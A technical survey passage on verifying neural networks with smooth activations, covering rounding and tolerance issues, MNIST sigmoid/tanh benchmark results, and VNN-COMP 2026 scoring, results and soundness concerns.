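The solver stops when its bounds are within a set distance of each other, called the optimality tolerance. Schweidtmann and Mitsos used 10⁻⁴ because their network was less accurate than that. Its mean squared error on test data from the function it had learned was 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, a typical error of about 0.02. The network's inaccuracy is a sensible reason to stop there when the goal is to find a good operating point, but not when the goal is to prove something about the network itself.

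The feasibility tolerance matters too, because errors of 10⁻⁶ in the neurons' equations can change h by 0.001 if the constant K in the proof is 1,000. The annual verification competition likewise allows a small numerical tolerance when checking counterexamples.

Rounding also breaks the first premise, because it leaves an error that narrower intervals cannot remove. For the cancelling neurons with m = 10⁻⁸, only about 12,400 pieces would be enough in exact arithmetic. But in single precision, numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding errors can exceed the margin.

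Rounding can also create false counterexamples. In the GELU example, double-precision arithmetic evaluates 3x − 1 as exactly 0 at the stored number closest to 1/3, so it computes h as 0. The true value there is positive, about 2 × 10⁻³³, so the stored number is not a counterexample. A real one does exist nearby, at exactly 1/3. But if the network had an extra bias of 10⁻⁴⁰, the property would be true and the computed value could still be misleadingly close to 0.

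Interval arithmetic can account for rounding by moving every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Puranik and Sahinidis explain that solvers built this way lose no solutions to rounding but are often slower than ordinary solvers. They also cite a simple integer problem by Neumaier and Shcherbina on which major commercial solvers returned wrong answers because of rounding.

A verifier can avoid such errors without replacing its LP solver. Neumaier and Shcherbina developed a way to get valid results by processing an ordinary solver's output. The verifier can take the solver's approximate multipliers and recompute the bound from them with outward rounding. The recomputed bound may be slightly weaker, but it is valid even if the multipliers are not optimal.

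A rigorous bound on h applies to the network as an exact mathematical function. The program that runs the network rounds its results, so the proof covers that program only if the margin exceeds the resulting error in h.

### Reading "undecided within epsilon"

Suppose a search with ε = 0.001 stops with L = −0.0004 and U = 0.0003. This result does not settle whether h > 0 everywhere, but it proves that h > −0.001 everywhere and that h < 0.001 for at least one input, which the search has found. For a classifier, no permitted change to the input can put a rival class ahead by as much as 0.001, and some permitted change reduces the correct class's lead to 0.0003.

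The proof of h > −0.001 may be enough if a small violation would be harmless. If any violation would be dangerous, the user should treat the property as unproved and the network as having almost no margin. The scale of h also matters, since a difference of 0.001 may be negligible between two class scores but not between two probabilities.

If p* is not 0, running the search again with a smaller ε will settle the question, given enough time and precision. Verifying a slightly smaller input region may be more practical. Shrinking the region never lowers p* and usually raises it, so a network that is undecided for changes of up to 1/255 may be provably robust for changes of up to 0.99/255.

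*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some of its queries. When GenBaB reaches its limit, p* may be close to 0 or the bounds may still be far apart, and the timeout alone doesn't show which. The final values of L and U would distinguish these cases, so a verifier should report them along with "unknown". If L is −5 and U is 2, more time or better bounds may help, but if both are within 10⁻⁶ of 0, further splitting may never produce an answer.

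## Benchmarks with smooth activations and how the tools performed

Most published evidence on smooth activations comes from a group of small MNIST classifiers that researchers have reused since the early tests of DeepPoly, and from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The MNIST networks use only sigmoid or only tanh, so the results directly reflect how well a tool handles those activations. Many of the competition networks also contain ReLUs, and a tool can do well on them while hardly ever splitting a smooth operation.

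### Eight MNIST networks with sigmoid or tanh

Shi and colleagues compare seven methods on four sigmoid and four tanh networks. In the table, "Conv" is a small convolutional network. Each tool tries to prove robustness for the first 100 test images, and ε is the permitted change to each pixel. The last row gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound tool can verify more than that.

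| Method | Sigmoid 6×100, ε = 0.015 | Sigmoid 6×200, ε = 0.012 | Sigmoid 9×100, ε = 0.015 | Sigmoid Conv, ε = 0.014 | Tanh 6×100, ε = 0.006 | Tanh 6×200, ε = 0.002 | Tanh 9×100, ε = 0.006 | Tanh Conv, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 30 | 43 | 38 | 30 | 38 | 39 | 18 | 16 |
| CROWN, fixed lines | 53 | 63 | 49 | 65 | 18 | 24 | 44 | 55 |
| PRIMA | 53 | 73 | 56 | 51 | 61 | 68 | 52 | 30 |
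| VeriNet | 65 | 81 | 56 | – | 31 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | 65 | 75 | 96 (disputed) | 63 | – | – | – | – |
| Tuned lines, no splitting | 62 | 81 | 62 | 84 | 65 | 72 | 58 | 69 |
| GenBaB | 71 | 83 | 62 | 92 | 65 | 78 | 59 | 75 |
| No counterexample found | 93 | 99 | 92 | 97 | 94 | 97 | 96 | 98 |

Across all eight networks, CROWN verifies 371 images with fixed lines. Tuning the lines raises this to 553, and adding splitting raises it to 585, so tuning contributes far more than splitting on these networks. The attack failed on 766 images, and GenBaB could not verify 181 of them.

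CROWN's fixed lines do better than DeepPoly's on all four sigmoid networks. On tanh, DeepPoly verifies about twice as many images as CROWN on the 6×100 network, but CROWN verifies more than twice as many as DeepPoly on the 9×100 network. The better fixed rule can therefore differ between networks with the same activation. Tuned lines beat both rules on every network.

Splitting does not increase the number of images proved on two networks. On the 9×100 sigmoid network, GenBaB proves 62 images with or without splitting, and another 30 with no known counterexample remain unproved. On the 6×100 tanh network, it proves 65 either way. Shi and colleagues blame loose initial bounds, possibly because these networks were not trained to be robust. In their tests on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, splitting added 180 proofs across 900 images. Among the MNIST networks, the best result is on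 the convolutional sigmoid network, where splitting raises the number proved from 84 to 92 and leaves only five images undecided.

VeriNet also splits neurons, but its results vary widely. It proves at least as many images as tuned lines do on two of the three sigmoid networks where it could run. On all three tanh networks, however, it proves fewer images than DeepPoly, which does not search. Shi and colleagues do not explain the tanh results. VeriNet uses fixed smallest-area lines, and if these suit the tanh networks poorly, every subproblem starts with a loose bound.

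Wu and colleagues reported 96 proofs for the 9×100 sigmoid network, which is more than the attack's limit of 92, so at least four must be false. No other method proved more than 62. The same software produced the results on the other three networks, so those results also deserve some caution, although the false proofs do not show that they are wrong.

The rows come from separate experiments. Shi and colleagues copied the DeepPoly and PRIMA results from the study that introduced PRIMA, and Wu and colleagues' results from the latter's own paper. They ran VeriNet themselves. Small differences between tools may therefore come from hardware or time limits. The cleanest comparison is between tuned lines and GenBaB, because both methods use the same software and start from the same bounds.

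### How the competition scores a tool

VNN-COMP began in 2020. Its scoring rules are similar for 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 2026 (Ladner and colleagues). Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Finishing faster earns no extra points.

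The organizers group related instances into sets. The best tool on each set gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so a set of 12 instances counts as much as a set of 1,080. Developers choose between equally priced cloud machines, some with a GPU and some with more processor cores.

α,β-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, won every year from 2023 to 2026. This says little about smooth activations. In 2026 the organizers listed a sigmoid, softmax or trigonometric function for only five of the 24 sets in the regular track. Even one of those five is doubtful. The listing for the object detector yolo gives it between 1 and 308 inputs, but the network takes colour images of 52 by 52 pixels, which have 8,112 values. The listed sigmoid may be a mistake too.

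The competition version of α,β-CROWN also does more than the published GenBaB method. Shi and colleagues describe GenBaB as keeping the intervals of intermediate layers fixed during the search. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN added a procedure in 2025 that tightens these intervals during the search, whether the search splits inputs or neurons. The developers report that it cut the running time by more than half when verifying the stability of neural network controllers. Hardware also changes between years. PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026, so any improvement in its results may be partly due to the hardware.

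### What the smooth sets contain

The competition has included sigmoid networks since at least 2021. The more recent benchmark sets combine smooth operations with larger networks and other kinds of layer. The table describes six sets from 2026, with average time limits calculated from each set's total time budget.

| Set | What the network does | Operations listed | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
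| dist_shift | Shears an MNIST digit, then classifies it | ReLU, sigmoid | 72 | 300 s |
| nn4sys | Predicts database positions, query sizes or video bitrates | ReLU, sigmoid | 194 | 111 s |
| ml4acopf | Plans electricity generation and measures constraint violations | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 69 | 600 s |
| vit | Classifies CIFAR-10 images with a Vision Transformer | Softmax, batch normalization | 200 | 100 s |
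| cgan | Generates a road scene with a vehicle and estimates its distance | Convolutions, with a vision transformer in some models | 21 | 1,029 s |
| Nonlinear cruise control | No description | No description | 50 | 101 s |

None of the descriptions of the 2026 sets mentions tanh or GELU activations, although the transformers in cgan may contain GELU. The experiments of Shi and colleagues are therefore a better source than the competition on how a tool handles those two functions.

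**dist_shift** comes from the developers of Marabou and uses the kind of combined generator and classifier that Wu and colleagues studied. Of the network's 792 inputs, 784 are the pixels of a fixed image. Only the other eight, which describe the shear, seem to vary.

The **nn4sys** networks replace parts of ordinary computer systems. Some properties limit the prediction error, and others require monotonicity, meaning a larger input must produce a larger output.

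The **ml4acopf** networks have two parts. The first contains only linear layers and ReLUs, and predicts how much power each generator should produce. The second calculates how far this plan violates physical constraints, and contains all the sigmoids and trigonometric functions. This second part is in the network only because the older specification format had no trigonometric functions. The four properties limit the violations of power balance, line capacity, generator output and voltage. The set's total time budget is 11.5 hours, although the competition rules allow only six hours per set.

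The **vit** set contains two small transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Their softmax operations turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, which requires exponentials and a division. Before choosing the instances, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images on which a strong attack succeeded, so the set contains no easy proofs and few, if any, counterexamples. This team, which develops the leading tool, also proposed nn4sys, so it designed two of the six sets.

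The cgan networks are large image generators with only five variable inputs. The property requires the estimated distance of the generated vehicle to stay close to the requested distance.

The nonlinear cruise-control set exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0, a new specification format that allows nonlinear operations in the property itself. The "nonlinear" in the set's name may therefore not refer to the network's activations.

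### Results in 2026

Each entry in the next table gives the number of proofs followed by the number of counterexamples. A dash means the organizers list no result for the tool. They omit tools that timed out on every instance of a set, but a tool may also be missing because it did not take part.

| Set | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | n2v | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
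| dist_shift | 72 | 64 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 64 + 8 | 49 + 8 | 64 + 8 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 + 0 | 184 + 0 | 163 + 0 | 121 + 0 | 37 + 0 | 31 + 0 | – |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 62 + 6 | 60 + 6 | 34 + 6 | 45 + 3 | 13 + 3 | 16 + 3 | – |
| vit | 200 | 123 + 0 | 111 + 0 | 70 + 0 | 63 + 0 | 20 + 0 | – | – |
| cgan | 21 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 12 | 8 + 11 | 4 + 12 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 11 | 0 + 7 |
| Cruise control | 50 | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 23 + 16 | 18 + 1 | – |

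α,β-CROWN solves at least as many instances as any other tool in the table on every set, but Vibecheck is close behind. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it came second overall in its first year. Its developers describe its tuning of lines as a method for ReLUs, yet it solved 66 of the 69 ml4acopf instances, compared with 68 for α,β-CROWN.

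Some benchmark sets separate the tools much better than others. Six tools solved every dist_shift instance, so this set no longer distinguishes between the top tools. On ml4acopf, PyRAT solved 40 instances and n2v only 16. The vit set is the hardest of the six sets for α,β-CROWN, which left 77 of the 200 instances undecided.

Some of the "proofs" counted in the competition are not mathematical proofs. NNV and its successor n2v include methods based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique with only probabilistic guarantees, and the results do not show which answers came from these methods. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling inputs and searching for extremes, and its developers call its positive answers "high-confidence but unsound". On cgan, the organizers counted nine of these answers as correct, one more than for any tool in the table, but SobolBox also lost points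 for two wrong answers.

The oddest result is on vit, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances. It received the full 100 points, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score for its 123 proofs to 61.5. Nobody found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so the organizers had no basis for a penalty. But no other tool confirmed the 77 that α,β-CROWN did not prove, and on dist_shift ACT gave wrong or invalid answers on seven of the eight instances for which other tools found counterexamples. Until someone checks them independently, these 77 claimed proofs are weak evidence that the properties hold.

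The 2026 report is also inconsistent about which sets belong to which track. Its table of set sizes puts ml4acopf and vit in the regular track, but its overview of the networks puts both in the extended track. The published scores agree with the table. Each set is worth at most 100 points, so the 16 sets that the overview assigns to the regular track could give at most 1,600 points, but α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 in that track.

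### Tuned lines alone in the competition

The 2026 competition included a baseline, SuperSimple, which Kaulen designed to show how many instances a simple method can solve. It lets readers estimate what the more elaborate tools add. SuperSimple first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN's fixed lines, and then tunes the lines, but it never splits the problem. Among the smooth sets, the organizers list its results for dist_shift, nn4sys and ml4acopf.

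| Set | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| dist_shift | 53 | 64 |
| nn4sys | 26 | 194 |
| ml4acopf | 17 | 62 |

On dist_shift, tuned lines are enough for 83% of the provable instances, another sign that this set has become easy. On the other two sets, α,β-CROWN proves several times as many instances as SuperSimple. We can't credit the whole difference to splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, and α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and, on smaller networks, a mixed-integer solver.

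The results on ml4acopf suggest that these other factors matter a lot. Shi and colleagues ran their verifier without splitting on an earlier version of the set and proved 16 of 23 instances, or 70%. In 2026, SuperSimple proved 25% of the 69 instances in the newer set. The newer set may be harder, but both methods stop after tuning, so a gap this wide probably also reflects hardware and settings.

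Even where splitting explains the difference, the tool may not be splitting smooth functions. Some nn4sys networks have a single input, and dist_shift seems to have eight that vary, so a verifier can split the inputs instead. PyRAT's developers describe splitting only for inputs and ReLU neurons, yet the tool solved all of dist_shift and 163 of the 194 nn4sys instances, so most proofs in these sets evidently do not require splitting the sigmoids.

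### Splitting only the ReLUs

Shi and colleagues tested this more directly by running their verifier on networks that contain both ReLUs and smooth operations, first without splitting, then splitting only the ReLUs, and finally splitting everything. All runs in the table that split used the BBPS branching heuristic. The Vision Transformers classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested at ε = 1/255. ViT-2-3 has two layers with three attention heads, and the other names follow the same pattern.

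| Network | No splitting | ReLU splits only | All splits | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-1-3 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| ViT-1-6 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| ViT-2-3 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| ViT-2-6 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| ml4acopf | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

On the transformers, splitting raises the number of proofs from 22 to 242, but splitting only the ReLUs already gives 235. On ml4acopf, ReLU splits account for five of the six proofs that splitting adds. A benchmark can therefore contain exponentials, products and sines and still mainly test how well a tool splits ReLUs.

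These transformers use ReLU where the standard Vision Transformer uses GELU. With GELU, the verifier would have no ReLUs to split, so any neuron splitting would have to be on smooth operations. The results above do not show how well that would work.

Smooth splits probably contribute little partly because the perturbations are small. On an interval of width 0.1 centred on 0, the gap between a ReLU and its chord reaches 0.025, while the gap for tanh is at most 0.001. On intervals this short, the ReLUs cause most of the error, so a good branching heuristic will split them first. The smooth operations would matter more on wider intervals.

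However, Shi and colleagues did not run the verifier with smooth splits only. Some of the 235 proofs might also be possible that way, so the seven extra proofs measure only what smooth splits add to ReLU splits, and smooth splits alone may achieve more.

LSTMs are a better test of smooth splitting because they contain sigmoids, tanhs and products but no ReLUs. The gains on them are modest. The table compares GenBaB with PROVER, a verifier designed for recurrent networks. Each network's name gives the number of steps in which it reads the image, followed by the number of hidden neurons.

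| LSTM | PROVER | Tuned lines, no splitting | GenBaB | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7-32, ε = 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-32, ε = 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-64, ε = 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, GenBaB leaves at least 80% of the images undecided. In an LSTM, errors can build up from step to step and each product combines the errors of two values, so the verifier may have to split many neurons before the bound improves much.

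Splitting can help more with attention. Shi and colleagues also tested three self-attention networks on 500 MNIST images with ε = 0.02, comparing GenBaB with an earlier method built around tighter softmax bounds. On the largest network, the earlier method verified 206 images, tuned lines alone verified 176, and GenBaB verified 232. On the middle one, splitting raised the count from 388 to 455, out of 479 images with no known counterexample. Splitting can therefore make up for weaker bounds on a particular function. Combining it with tighter softmax bounds might verify more images, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

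### Counterexamples close to the boundary

The competition has to decide which tool is right when one proves a property and another reports a counterexample. Rounding makes this difficult when the margin is close to 0. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's constraints by a small amount. A property that was true as written could become false under these relaxed constraints, so one tool could correctly prove it while another reported a counterexample that the rules accepted.

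In 2026, the organizers adopted a stricter check. They run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of standard software and sort the result into one of three groups:

- If the input and the computed output both satisfy the definition of a counterexample exactly, the answer is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points.
- If the input satisfies its constraints exactly but the output misses by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points. It cannot count against a tool that claimed a proof.
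- Anything else is incorrect.

Suppose the true worst-case margin is 0.00005, so the property h > 0 holds. A tool that proves this earns 10 points. A tool that submits the input with the lowest margin as a counterexample also earns 10, because the network's output for that input misses the condition h ≤ 0 by only 0.00005. The rule keeps both tools from losing points over rounding errors, but readers can't tell from a correct score on such an instance whether the property is true.

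The cruise-control set seems to contain a case like this. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so at least one from each tool must be for a property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved. None of the three tools received a penalty, most likely because the disputed counterexamples fell within the tolerance. If so, all three earned full points for contradictory answers.

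The check also depends on the software that runs the network. The organizers point out that the reference output is rounded and can differ from the exact value a verifier analyzes. Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but an input extremely close to the boundary might still get a different verdict on another system.

### Hard instances without a known answer

A more basic problem is that nobody knows the right answer to most hard instances in advance. The organizers can refute a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. If a property is false but no tool finds a counterexample, a tool that wrongly claims a proof gets 10 points and one that returns "unknown" gets none. The vit set is especially vulnerable to this because its designers removed the images on which their attack succeeded. They warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

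Two of the 2026 sets address the problem by using instances whose answers the designers already know. One encodes logic puzzles. The other, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on SoundnessBench. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one, which brought its only penalty of the year. Both sets use only ReLU networks, so they do not test the code that bounds sigmoid, tanh or GELU. That code needs testing at least as much, since a slightly wrong tangent point can make a bound invalid.

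A network with smooth activations and deliberately hidden counterexamples would help distinguish sound tools from unsound ones that happened to answer correctly. Such networks are feasible, since a 2024 study cited by the vit set's developers tests soundness on models including Vision Transformers. A stronger safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition, is for tools to submit proofs with their answers.
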